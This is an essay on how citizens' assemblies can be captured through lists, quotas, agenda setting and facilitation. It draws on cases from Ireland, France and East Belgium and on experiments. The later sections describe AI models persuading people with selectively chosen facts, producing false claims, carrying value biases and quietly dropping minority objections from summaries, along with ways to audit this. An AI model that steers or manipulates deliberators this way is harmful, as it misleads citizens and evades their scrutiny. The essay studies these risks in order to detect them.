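All these algorithms start with a pool and a set of quotas that someone else supplies. Spada asks whether organisers should also set quotas for income, personality, political leaning or past political activity, and there is no mathematical answer. Each new quota protects one group but usually makes individual chances less equal and gives people another trait to lie about. Organisers may sincerely leave out a category because of these drawbacks, or they may use the drawbacks as an excuse.

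The list of people to invite comes even earlier, and every available list is incomplete. An address file misses people without a fixed address, and the Irish assembly's requirement that members be entitled to vote in referendums excluded many foreign residents. Eligibility rules like this are deliberate filters, even if nobody intends them to favour a side. So are rules against politicians or campaigners, which exist to keep out people with a stake in the outcome. The Irish assembly asked members to confirm that they weren't acting as advocates on any of its topics.

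Separating filtering from self-selection requires figures for each stage. If the people invited differ from the population, the difference comes from the list or from how organisers sampled it. If the volunteers differ from the people invited, the difference comes mostly from self-selection, though organisers influence that through pay, dates and the wording of the letter. If the members differ from the volunteers, the difference comes from the quotas and the software. Climate Assembly UK's table compares its members only with the population, so it shows that the final panel was balanced on the chosen traits but not how skewed the volunteer pool was.

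As in Florence, people watching the draw would not be able to tell that names were missing from the list. If someone removed a few thousand addresses in the districts most opposed to a policy, the people at those addresses would never receive a letter.

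## Who sets the question and who handles the answer: case studies of national assemblies

Assembly members receive a question that somebody else wrote, even if every household gets an invitation and the selection software works perfectly. Pfeffer (2024), in *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies*, points out that whoever words the question and rules out options also influences how much time each proposal gets, which depends on the number and complexity of proposals, the assembly's length and whether members split into groups.

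An assembly with 40 hours for discussion could give ten proposals four hours each, but 100 proposals only 24 minutes each. Splitting the members into groups allows more time per proposal, but then most members never work on most of what the assembly recommends. Climate Assembly UK divided its members this way, and officials doubted that such small groups could speak for the whole assembly, according to research Pfeffer cites.

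Governments have given up very different amounts of control over the agenda. In Finland, the government wrote 14 climate proposals and asked assembly members to appraise them. A panel with that task can reject proposals but has little opportunity to suggest new ones. Danish members helped shape their agenda, and citizens in East Belgium set their own.

A narrow question does not by itself show capture. Pfeffer interviewed 14 people who had commissioned, organised, advised or studied climate assemblies. Those who thought a government wanted to act generally favoured narrow agendas, because officials can use a detailed answer to a question they are already working on, while those who thought it was unwilling preferred open agendas, which let members challenge its assumptions. Most leaned towards the first view, though Pfeffer notes that interviews like these can suggest an agenda's effects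 but can't test them.

A narrow question makes some things harder to discuss. Bacchi (2024) argues in *Citizens assemblies and WPR* that when experts see their job as supplying evidence on a government's question, it becomes very difficult for anyone to examine the question itself.

### How politicians chose the Irish topics

Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, set the tasks of the 2016 to 2018 Citizens' Assembly in a resolution passed in July 2016. The Citizens' Assembly's *The Manner in Which Referenda Are Held & Fixed Term Parliaments* (2018) reproduces the resolution, which lists five topics. The first was the Eighth Amendment, a constitutional clause from 1983 that gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's and so prohibited nearly all abortions. The others were the ageing population, fixed-term parliaments, how the country holds referendums, and how the state could "make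 Ireland a leader in tackling climate change".

The resolution's wording gave members more freedom on some topics than on others. On abortion, it only named the amendment, so members could recommend keeping it. On climate change, it assumed that Ireland should be a leader, so members were left to discuss how it could become one.

The topics came largely from coalition bargaining. Farrell, Suiter and Harris (2018) report in *‘Systematizing’ constitutional deliberation* that the minority government needed the support of Katherine Zappone, an independent member of parliament who made action on abortion a condition. They assume that fixed-term parliaments went on the list to reassure another group of independents, who feared a snap election. The Greens were in opposition but got climate change added by amending the resolution. This also suited Fine Gael, the main governing party, which was under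 international pressure to cut emissions but relied on farmers' votes.

Saintraint and Suiter (2024), in *Strategic Motivations and Normative Objectives*, asked 13 Irish politicians why their parties use assemblies. Several said that handing over a divisive issue helped parties form a coalition without settling it first. Others complained that their colleagues were avoiding responsibility. The politicians also said they could generally predict the direction of an assembly's recommendations from the topic, its breadth and how it was presented. If they are right, a government can influence the answer just by choosing what to ask. But the interviews have an obvious weakness, because ten of the 13 politicians belonged to governing parties, and when they described using assemblies to deflect voters' discontent, they attributed the tactic to other parties.

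Critics have read the abortion assembly as a way to manufacture consent for a controversial decision, a possibility that The Loop's *Can citizens' assemblies save our ailing democracies?* raises about such bodies in general. Opinion polls already showed strong support for liberalising the law before the assembly met, so the government could have guessed roughly what members would say. But the government was also internally divided, facing criticism from the United Nations and dependent on Zappone's vote. It might have convened the assembly either to get cover for a decision it had already made or because it couldn't reach one. The members went further than many politicians expected, which would be surprising if ministers had planned the result.

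The assembly spent nine and a half days on abortion, four on climate change and one on fixed-term parliaments. Farrell and colleagues think climate change clearly needed more time, and attribute the difference partly to budgets and political priorities.

Members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly could not add topics. The earlier Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 could take up other constitutional questions once it had finished its list. Mary Laffoy, the judge who chaired the Citizens' Assembly, argued in its final report that the tighter limit prevented any individual or group from gaining excessive influence, and that parliament should keep control of the topics. The limit does make it harder for an outside campaign to get its cause in front of the members, but it doesn't stop parliament from keeping an awkward subject away from them.

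### Who wrote the abortion ballot

The resolution required the assembly to decide by majority vote, so someone had to turn five weekends of discussion into a ballot paper. According to the Citizens' Assembly (2017) transcript of the final weekend, members submitted suggestions in March, and the secretariat collated them. Laffoy then led the drafting, which she estimated took about 15 hours, with help from the secretariat and a group of legal and medical experts. Members received the draft before Easter and could propose changes before each vote. She could adjourn to consider a proposed change, and she warned members that an amendment might make other parts of the ballot inconsistent.

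The prime minister appoints both the chair and the secretary of an Irish assembly. Saintraint (2026), in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, points out that this is in tension with the OECD's guideline that a team at arm's length from the commissioning authority should run the process. Civil servants whom Saintraint and Suiter interviewed replied that the public already trusts them to run core state institutions. They have a point, but most of those institutions don't exist to give the government independent advice. Some of the politicians in the 2024 study also thought the chair and secretary had too much influence.

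Members of the Citizens' Assembly did change the abortion ballot. The *Draft Full Ballot Paper* listed eight possible reasons for a lawful abortion, and the final version listed 13. The additions included socio-economic reasons and a "risk" to the woman's health as well as a "serious risk". The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that members also had the pregnant woman's rights added to a question that had mentioned only those of the unborn. Many members wanted to make recommendations on wider policy, so Laffoy invited written comments, and the assembly drew five further recommendations from them.

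Members first voted on whether to keep the existing constitutional text in full. A vote to keep it would have ended the voting. Otherwise they would choose between deleting it and replacing or amending it. If they chose to replace or amend it, they would decide in a third ballot whether the new text should leave abortion law to parliament or set limits on it. The last ballot dealt with reasons and time limits.

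On the first ballot, 79 members voted for change and 12 for keeping the text. On the second, 50 voted to replace or amend it and 39 to delete it, with two abstentions. The organisers intended the 12 who had opposed any change to be able to vote again. If all 12 voted to replace or amend the text, then deletion led by 39 to 38 among the members who wanted change. The ballot was secret, so nobody can know whether this happened. Letting the losing side keep voting was reasonable, since its members also had views on the second-best outcome, but the assembly might have made a different recommendation under a different rule.

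The second vote also led to a public dispute. The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reported that some members said they had voted against deletion because Laffoy had advised that it might create legal uncertainty. One was no longer sure that the advice was right. If six members had voted the other way, deletion would have won by 45 to 44. Laffoy replied that nobody could be certain of the legal consequences, and cited a paper by a senior barrister, Brian Murray, who had told members that deletion might not lead to a more liberal law. She refused to hold the vote again.

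Both positions are defensible. The members objected that legal advice had narrowed their options just before a close vote, and Laffoy would have misled them by presenting deletion as legally simple. Nothing suggests that she wanted a particular result, but the dispute shows how much members can depend on one person's account of what an option means. Carolan (2017), in *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*, thought that members had real input into the process but that the material had taken on a legal framing. Such a framing lets lawyers make the final decision about which options are workable.

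Members had much less time to correct a draft when a topic got only one weekend. For the topic of referendums, Laffoy and the advisers wrote the ballot on Saturday evening, and members discussed it and voted on Sunday. Laffoy didn't think this had silenced anyone, but she warned that it could have. She recommended at least two weekends per topic so that no chair or secretariat could take over the process.

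Because the assembly published its drafts and transcripts, outsiders can trace most of these changes to the people who proposed and approved them. The documents don't show how the same members would have voted on a different ballot, or after hearing from a lawyer who thought deletion was safe.

### Two referendums, two kinds of follow-through

The resolution also required the abortion report to go to a committee of both houses and then to a parliamentary debate. The assembly delivered the report in June 2017, and the committee finished its work in December. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved replacing the Eighth Amendment with a clause allowing parliament to regulate abortion by law. This was close to what the assembly had recommended.

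Parliament followed the assembly less closely when it wrote the law. It permitted abortion on request up to 12 weeks, and after that only if the woman's life or health was at serious risk or the foetus had a condition likely to be fatal before or soon after birth. In the assembly, 80% of members had supported allowing abortion for serious foetal abnormalities that were not likely to be fatal, and 72% for socio-economic reasons, according to Laffoy's evidence to the Oireachtas (2017). Some of them wanted a limit later than 12 weeks in those cases, which the law did not allow.

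The other topics had no such route through parliament. The government had promised to respond to every recommendation, but the resolution set no deadline. By October 2018, Farrell and colleagues could find no government reaction to the recommendations on ageing, referendums or fixed-term parliaments, though parliament had set up a committee to consider those on climate. Laffoy urged parliament to set a deadline and a procedure in advance for any future assembly.

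In March 2024, Ireland held two referendums on subjects that a later assembly, on gender equality, had considered. One concerned an article of the constitution that refers to a woman's "life within the home". The assembly had wanted to replace it with a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The government instead asked voters to approve a clause under which the state would "strive" to support care that family members give one another. The government's wording left out care in the wider community and made the duty much weaker.

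The second referendum concerned the definition of the family. The assembly had recommended that constitutional protection no longer be limited to families based on marriage. The government's text extended protection to families based on "other durable relationships", a phrase opponents called unclear.

Voters rejected the care amendment by 74% to 26% and the family amendment by 68% to 32%. Turnout was about 44%, compared with 64% in 2018. The government's departure from the assembly's wording may be only part of why it lost. Some people voted against the care amendment because they thought it promised carers and disabled people too little, but others wanted no change and would probably have opposed the assembly's version too. The campaigns also differed in how much attention they attracted and how long the public had been debating the issue. Saintraint and Suiter, who did their interviews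 before the vote, say only that the defeat has many explanations.

The comparison is more useful as evidence of who controlled the text. In both years the assembly could recommend a change to the constitution, but the government and parliament wrote the words that people voted on. In 2024 the government kept the subject but changed the commitment. A duty to take reasonable measures might have led to court cases and high costs, so cost and legal caution are more likely explanations than pressure from an interest group, though confirming this would require the drafting papers.

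### France: a fixed target and a promise

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had a more specific task. Its 150 members had to work out how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Emmanuel Macron announced the convention in 2019, after months of protests that had started over a fuel tax.

A fixed target takes the most basic decision away from the members, who were not asked to decide whether 40% was too much or too little, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. But a target can also protect them, because a government that has set one can't easily dismiss a strong proposal as excessive without suggesting another way to reach the target.

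The members had a lot of freedom on everything else. Pfeffer uses the convention as an example of an assembly that a president started but that still produced disruptive ideas, such as making ecocide (severe destruction of the environment) a crime. Such examples suggest that a body convened by the powerful can propose things they don't want.

Macron had also promised that the proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. The promise was ambiguous from the start, because a president can send parliament a bill but can't force parliament to pass it, and many proposals were not yet in a form that could become law. In June 2020 the convention presented 149 proposals. Macron rejected three and promised to pursue the other 146. The government then wrote its own climate bill, which was weaker in many places than what the members had proposed, and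 parliament passed it in 2021.

How many proposals France adopted depends on what counts as adoption. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected far fewer routes. A minister could fairly count this proposal as adopted, even if a convention member could fairly say the government had rejected most of it. France did not have the power to adopt some of the other proposals. For instance, the convention asked the government to press for changes in the European Union, and Pfeffer notes that the government responded by describing the state of negotiations.

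The published totals therefore varied widely. Ministers reached a high figure by counting partial measures and work in progress. In early 2021 the French environmental news site Reporterre counted only proposals that the government had taken up unchanged, and arrived at about 10%. At their final session that February, the members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of ten on average.

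A better count would record whether each proposal was adopted as written, weakened, delayed, rejected or outside the government's power. It would also give more weight to the proposals that would cut emissions most. A government that adopts 100 minor measures but drops the five most effective ones will have a high adoption rate and a poor climate policy. Even a careful count would not explain why the government acted as it did.

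### Why governments pick and choose

Saintraint and Suiter observe that politicians can ignore recommendations they dislike while using the assembly's prestige to strengthen the case for those they accept. A long list of recommendations makes this easier because, as Pfeffer explains, a government is more likely to be held to account for rejecting one proposal out of ten than one out of 100.

But a government can also reject a proposal for ordinary reasons, such as cost. Pfeffer's interviewees complained that most assemblies had produced long wish lists without saying which measures mattered most or how to pay for them. A finance ministry that receives such a list has to set the priorities itself. A German assembly on nutrition tried to avoid this by limiting its members to nine recommendations, so they had to choose.

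Politicians may also reject a proposal because they expect it to lose them votes. Assembly members don't face voters afterwards, which is part of the case for choosing them by lot, but the politicians who receive their report do. A minister who drops a popular assembly's proposal because it would lose rural seats may be timid, but this is how elections are supposed to influence a government. Pfeffer notes that unexpected early elections also interfered with the results of assemblies in Spain and Berlin.

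Governments may also misunderstand what the members wanted. In the official Irish results, 64% of members supported abortion without restriction as to reasons. Simple repeal lost, and 87% voted against keeping the existing text in full. Saintraint and Suiter, however, report that 64% voted for repeal, almost the same as the referendum result. If specialists can confuse these figures, ministers can too. The mistake matters because the apparent match has helped convince Irish politicians that assemblies are a good guide to public opinion.

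Saintraint and Suiter take selective adoption as a sign of good faith. They argue that if assemblies existed only to endorse what politicians had already decided, politicians would have no need to pick and choose among the results. This is a fair point against the most cynical view, but it doesn't rule out partial control. A ministry might choose a question that favours its own plan, get most of what it wanted, and then drop the few recommendations that surprised it.

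Full adoption can be just as hard to interpret. After a civil society group ran a climate assembly in Germany in 2021, the new coalition's programme overlapped with many of the assembly's proposals. Pfeffer's interviews with policymakers indicated that the assembly had not caused the overlap, because the parties had already agreed on those policies. A comparison of the two documents alone would have greatly overstated the assembly's influence.

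In the French case, evidence of capture might be a letter from an airline asking for the two-and-a-half-hour limit, followed by a ministry draft that adopted the limit against the advice of the ministry's own officials. One such case would not show how common capture is. Researchers mostly study national assemblies that attracted attention, and there is far less evidence about who wrote the questions for several hundred local assemblies or what happened to their answers.

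A government can also avoid an unwelcome answer more simply, by not convening an assembly. Ireland has no legal mechanism for convening one without the government's support. Saintraint reports that, as of January 2026, the current government had chosen not to convene one.

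## Who informs and steers the members: experiments with people and with AI models

Nobody can know how Ireland's assembly would have voted on abortion after different legal advice, but researchers can answer this kind of question on a smaller scale with experiments. They randomly assign different facilitators or material to similar groups and compare the groups' conclusions.

### Facilitators with opinions

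*The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) reports an experiment conducted during a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island state off West Africa. The meetings' facilitators came from a randomly selected group of civil society leaders and public officials. Some ran more than one meeting, so the researchers could check whether meetings with the same facilitator reached similar conclusions. On many questions, the facilitator's identity accounted for more than a third of the variation between meetings.

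That share is hard to interpret alone, because grouping meetings by facilitator will always seem to explain some of the variation. If 20 facilitators ran three meetings each and had no influence, their identities would still account for 19/59, or about 32%, of the variation on average. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland 2013) reports a more telling result: opinions moved towards the facilitators' own preferences. The researchers recorded those preferences a week after the meetings, so the groups may have influenced the facilitators. But that influence alone would not explain why meetings with the same facilitator ended up alike.

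In a 2007 experiment, Spada and Vreeland controlled what facilitators said to 107 students on a politics course at Yale University. The students voted on whether their coursework would be three short papers or one short paper and one long one, and they voted separately on the exams. The results were binding, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment. They met in 24 groups of four to six and discussed each question for 15 minutes before a secret ballot. The facilitators were graduate students. Some stayed neutral, while others read out three short statements supporting one option, nodded when students agreed and shook their heads when they didn't.

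With neutral facilitators, 17% of students voted for the long paper. Facilitators who favoured it raised that share by about 20 percentage points. In the vote on exams, 94% of students with neutral facilitators wanted a midterm as well as a final. Facilitators who argued for a single final exam reduced that share by about 20 percentage points. Facilitators who supported the option most students already preferred had smaller and less certain effects, partly because few students were left to persuade.

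The effects are large for an intervention of three short statements, but they are based on few people. Only 32 students heard the case for the long paper, so a difference of 20 percentage points is six or seven votes. Spada and Vreeland's main statistical tests also treat each student's vote as independent. But one persuasive student could have swayed a whole table, so the results are probably less precise than the tests suggest.

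In some groups, chosen at random, everyone had to have a chance to speak before anyone could speak twice. This rule seemed to raise support for the less popular option by about 17 points in the first discussion, almost as much as a biased facilitator did, but it had no clear effect in the second. A facilitator might therefore be able to help or hurt a minority view by choosing when to enforce a rule that sounds neutral.

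Other experiments have found less influence. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of Tanzanian voters to discuss how to use the country's new natural gas reserves, and found no sign that facilitators had affected the results. Spada and Vreeland mention an earlier study that found no robust difference between the effects of active and passive facilitators, none of whom expressed views. These findings are compatible with the Yale result, since facilitators who don't share their opinions should have less effect than those who argue for one side.

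Boudreau et al. (2025), in *Leaders in Social Movements*, worked with a union confederation in Myanmar and placed union leaders at random in workers' discussions about an upcoming minimum-wage negotiation. The leaders had a real interest in the outcome, and groups with a leader moved towards agreement on the union's preferred policy. This didn't necessarily harm the workers, whose interests the union was supposed to represent, and building agreement is part of a union leader's job. But an employer's representative with similar skills could presumably try the same thing.

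Some facilitators steer participants much more forcefully than any experimenter would. One of the Yale researchers attended weekly meetings of the council that oversees participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help decide how to spend city money. Facilitators there interrupted, shouted, and warned participants that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects.

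### Learning from a briefing or being steered by it

Researchers can distinguish learning from steering by giving similar groups different briefings. Suppose half of each group supports a policy beforehand. If support rises to 60% in the group that hears only advocates, falls to 40% in the group that hears only critics and stays at 50% in the group that hears both, the result depends on who gave the briefing. If it rises to 65% in all three groups, members have probably learned something that both sides accept, though both sides could be wrong about it.

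By this test, the Yale facilitators were steering. They discussed the same course with similar groups of students but moved them in opposite directions. They did this by prompting students to think about different considerations, without saying anything misleading. For example, facilitators using one script pointed out that a short paper takes less time to write, while those using another pointed out that three papers require three different ideas.

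In the Tanzanian experiment, some participants received only information, while others also heard from nationally recognised experts and talked in small groups. Hearing from experts and talking in groups increased support for independent oversight of gas revenue, limits on government borrowing, and selling gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home. Information alone did not explain these changes, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the experts from that of the discussion. If most of the experts favoured limits on borrowing, participants may have been deferring to them.

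Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, note that there has been little evidence either way on whether public deliberation does more for people than thinking an issue through alone. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, developed a statistical method to measure how members of small groups influence each other. Without such measurements, researchers could mistake a persuasive member's influence for the facilitator's, or the reverse.

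Opposing testimony probably helps. Spada and Vreeland cite research in political psychology showing that opposing messages can offset each other. They suggest pairing facilitators who hold different views and warning members beforehand that facilitators may influence them, since people who expect persuasion tend to resist it. Neither the Yale nor the Tanzanian experiment replaced one expert with another or changed the order in which they spoke. That leaves a large gap in the evidence, because someone has to choose the witnesses for every assembly, including East Belgium's permanent one, which has expert lists.

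### The Habermas Machine

An AI model can do much of a facilitator's work, including explaining the topic, answering questions, and writing down what a group thinks. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the best-known experiment, which concerns group statements. The team, led from Google DeepMind, named its system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions depend on free and reasoned discussion.

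Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question. A language model then drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote. The system combines the predicted rankings as if the members had voted, and shows the group the drafts that do best. Members criticise the winning draft, the first model writes new versions that take account of the criticism, and members choose among them.

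More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the trials. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and outside judges rated the machine's statements clearer and fairer. The human mediators were other participants, not professional facilitators, so this was a fairly weak comparison. Group members' views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people simply exchanged opinions. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample produced similar results.

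The trials also provide some measured evidence on minority views. Support for the majority position grew during the process, but the revised statements included points from the minority's criticisms. Asking for criticism seems important because it gave dissenters a chance to notice that something was missing.

The underlying language model dated from 2022, so the trials are a poor guide to how well today's models write. But newer models would not remove the opportunities for control. The system looks for a statement that members will endorse, and a vague statement may please everyone by leaving out the point they disagree about. Members can also choose only among the drafts they see. If no draft mentions compensation for people who lose their jobs, even a fair vote can't select it. Controlling the purses in Florence limited the draw in a similar way.

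Researchers have also tested automated facilitation of live discussion. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues ask whether automated facilitation could spread the benefits of deliberation to far more voters than an assembly can seat. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues designed an experiment comparing automated facilitation online with human facilitation online and face to face, to see whether people learn and form opinions differently. Such comparisons help show whether an automated facilitator does the job well, but they are less useful for judging capture because all the facilitators are supposed to be neutral. A test of capture would also need an automated facilitator with secret instructions to favour one side.

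### What makes a model persuasive

Much larger experiments have tested models used to persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

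Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's opinions by about 8.3 points compared with a control group. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than any other strategy, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average.

This is awkward for assemblies, because a briefing is supposed to supply relevant facts. A model told to promote a policy may look much like one explaining it thoroughly. Talking with a model also persuaded people more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for one model and 52% for another. Replacing the briefing booklet with a chatbot might therefore give more influence to whoever controls the briefing.

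The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. But the false claims did not seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. A group with a stake in the outcome could therefore probably get most of the persuasive effect by selecting true facts that favor its side, and checking each claim would not reveal the bias.

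Size mattered less than post-training, the adjustments developers make after a model's initial training on text. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, while Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add only about 1.6 points. They also built a program to predict which of a dozen draft replies would persuade a participant most. Choosing replies with it raised a small, freely available model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the older GPT-4o. A contractor that wanted to slant an assembly would therefore not need help from a leading AI company.

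In a follow-up on GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained after a month, so a 10-point change would shrink to about 4 points. But the immediate effect matters more if members vote on the afternoon of the briefing.

Nobody in these conversations presented the other side, and participants didn't discuss what they had heard with anyone else. The participants were paid volunteers with little reason to check the model's claims. An assembly with opposing witnesses would probably show smaller effects. The figures measure movement on a scale of agreement, so a 10-point effect does not mean 10% of people would change their votes.

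### The views a model starts with

A model can favour a side without anyone telling it to. In July 2026 The Economist gave 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. It placed each model on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with economic security to concern with personal freedom. According to the findings quoted in *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, most models were more secular and placed more weight on freedom than even the Western democracies closest to them. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception on religion.

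The Economist also asked the models questions from a survey of American voters. Most leaned left when they answered in English, and their overall positions resembled those of Democrats. But they differed on particular questions. Grok mostly agreed that very rich people usually deserve their success, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed. An assembly on wealth taxes could therefore get a different introduction to the subject depending on which company supplied the model.

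The blog's author blames the leftward tilt on the academics who build the models, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation. Training text also matters. In its answers, a model trained only on text from before 1931 rated God as extremely important and favoured law and order more strongly than any of the leading models did. The Economist also describes research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who put political questions to several models in 38 languages. The less media freedom a country had, the more answers in its language favoured its government, compared with answers in English. Even if an assembly with members from many countries used a single model, members might receive different briefings depending on their language.

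For a larger comparison in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and converted the answers into scores on ten broad values, such as tradition, security and achievement. They also scored about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on the same values. The models' scores, especially those of proprietary models, clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range.

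Their measure of distance takes account of both average values and how much individual answers vary. In outline, it is

*W*² = (distance between the averages)² + a term for differences in spread.

The two most different countries were 0.484 apart. Most models were further than that from even the country they most resembled, and about 92% of the squared gap came from the difference in averages. Eleven of the 21 models the researchers examined most closely also gave less varied answers than the people of any country. One person who answered the same survey many times would also vary less than a whole nation, so this result is not very surprising, but it is relevant to an assembly that uses one model in place of many human facilitators.

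Survey answers are an imperfect measure of a model's values. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites research showing that small changes in wording can significantly alter the answers. It also criticises earlier studies for treating each answer separately. A model could match the public's average answer to every question and still combine those answers in a way that almost no real person does. A model that gives secular answers to a questionnaire may still summarise a religious member's argument fairly. The surveys give organisers a reason to test a model's briefings and summaries, but can't replace that test.

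Some evidence suggests that people absorb a model's slant. In an experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, which The Economist also described, American Democrats who talked to a model with a Republican bias became much more likely to take Republican positions. Republicans shifted similarly toward Democratic positions after talking to a model with a Democratic bias. The effect was stronger when nobody had warned participants about the bias.

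An assembly on AI has a further problem if a model briefs its members, because the model is describing its own industry. Dolan's *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (2026) reports research in which models such as GPT-4 were much more optimistic than people about the creation of human-level AI. GPT-4 is now an old model, and optimism could be the right view, but members deciding how fast companies should develop AI would want to know if their briefing was similarly optimistic. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* makes models choose repeatedly between pairs of people, companies or countries and ranks the results. Organisers could use a similar test to see whether a model favours the company that made it.

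### One model at every table

Using the same model at every table of an assembly removes a protection that human facilitators partly provide, which is that different people's biases can cancel out. Suppose 100 members sit at 20 tables, each with its own facilitator, and each facilitator's bias typically moves a table about 10 points in one direction or the other. If the biases are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the assembly's average will typically be off by 10/√20, or about 2.2 points. If one model with a bias of the same size runs every table, the whole assembly moves by 10 points.

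Human facilitators are rarely that independent, since the same firm may hire and train them all. If half the variance in their biases is shared, the assembly's typical error rises from 2.2 points to about 7.2. The model is still worse, but by much less than in the first comparison.

The model's briefing also affects how members judge what they hear from each other. Members who are unsure about a claim may ask people from another table. If every table heard the claim from the same source, the other table's agreement will seem to confirm it even though nobody has checked it independently.

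The next risk comes when the model summarises the discussion. Suppose 12 of the 100 members object to a plan because it would hurt night workers, and they are spread randomly across the 20 tables. About ten tables will have at least one of them. But if the model is instructed to report only points that at least two people at a table raised, the objection will appear in only about two table reports. A second summary, which combines the 20 reports and keeps the most common points, will probably drop the objection, even though nobody decided to remove it.

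Merging points can have the same effect. The model might combine the objection about night workers with complaints about noise and parking, and report that "some members raised concerns about local impacts". That would be accurate, but a minister reading it wouldn't know that the plan had a specific problem that might be fixable.

None of this requires bad intent, and a human note-taker would also have to shorten the discussion. But an organiser could exploit it by choosing the threshold after seeing which objections it would remove. This is harder to notice when there is more text to summarise, and Landemore's plan for consulting the public through AI platforms would produce far more than any member could read.

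Members remember what they said, so they can complain if the table report omits their objection, provided they see the report before the model combines it with the others. They have much less protection against an omission from the briefing, because they may never learn that the missing fact exists.

### Whether outsiders could check

AI models have an advantage over human facilitators because organisers can publish a model's instructions and logs, and outsiders can rerun it. An auditor could give the model the same discussion 100 times with the original instructions and 100 times with neutral ones, then count how often each set of summaries mentioned night workers. Nobody can run this test on a human facilitator, and a recording might miss cues such as a nod. Spada and Vreeland warn that influence through human facilitators can be subtle and hard to detect.

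Auditors would need many runs because a model can give different answers to the same query. Zhang and colleagues asked two models to predict which emoji went with a piece of text, using settings meant to keep randomness low, and repeated each query five times. More than half of the queries produced inconsistent answers. A single summary that omits an objection is therefore weak evidence that the instructions caused the omission. If the objection were missing from 90 of 100 summaries under the original instructions but only 20 of 100 under neutral ones, that would be strong evidence.

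Publishing the instructions doesn't reveal how the company trained the model. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness because of changes in post-training, which wouldn't appear in anything the organiser wrote. The supplier might also withdraw the model before an auditor can test it. Complete logs would contain members' private remarks, so organisers may have good reasons not to publish them, but a supplier with something to hide could give the same reasons.

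Organisers could also use several models and assign them to tables at random. They could then measure each model's influence much as Humphreys and colleagues measured facilitators' influence. If members at tables with one supplier's model consistently favoured that supplier more than members at other tables did, organisers would have a reason to investigate.

Using several models helps only with biases that they don't share. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models tended to adopt the perspectives of the companies and countries that built them, which suggests that varying the suppliers would help. But *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that American values persist in Chinese models, and Zhang and colleagues found that models from many companies cluster together. All three findings could be true, since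 models may share broad values and still disagree about specific issues such as Taiwan. Agreement among five models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts. A briefing written by people who disagree with each other would be a better comparison than a sixth model.

### Longer assemblies and determined outsiders

The students at Yale talked about each question for 15 minutes, and the British participants talked to a model for nine minutes, while Ireland's assembly spent five weekends on abortion. Extra time could weaken a facilitator's influence, because members can read other sources and hear more objections. It could also strengthen that influence, because a biased facilitator can repeat the message at the next meeting if members have become less persuaded since the last one.

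Stakes could also strengthen or weaken the effects. Spada and Vreeland point to research showing that motivated people who understand a topic are harder to persuade. Their students fit that description because the vote determined their own coursework, yet the facilitators still influenced them. Assembly members are often just as motivated, but many start out knowing little about the subject, so they may be easier to influence than students discussing their own exams.

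The experiments are least informative about outsiders who badly want to win. In most of them, researchers did the steering. They followed a script, kept within ethical rules and had no stake in the result. A company facing expensive regulation could try several approaches, keep the one that worked best and hide it. But its opponents would be looking for interference, which nobody was doing at Yale. Researchers could test both effects by hiring one team to steer a practice assembly through its AI model and another to catch the first.

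## A permanent assembly designed against capture: interviews in East Belgium

Most of the assemblies discussed so far met once and dissolved, so their members had little time to notice steering or respond to it. In February 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking Community (East Belgium) created a permanent system, the Citizens' Dialogue. One of its designers later said that the design team had seen agenda setting as the stage most open to manipulation from above, and had therefore given it to citizens drawn by lot.

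The Community has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2022), but its parliament makes laws on subjects such as health and education.

### A council, its assemblies and a secretariat

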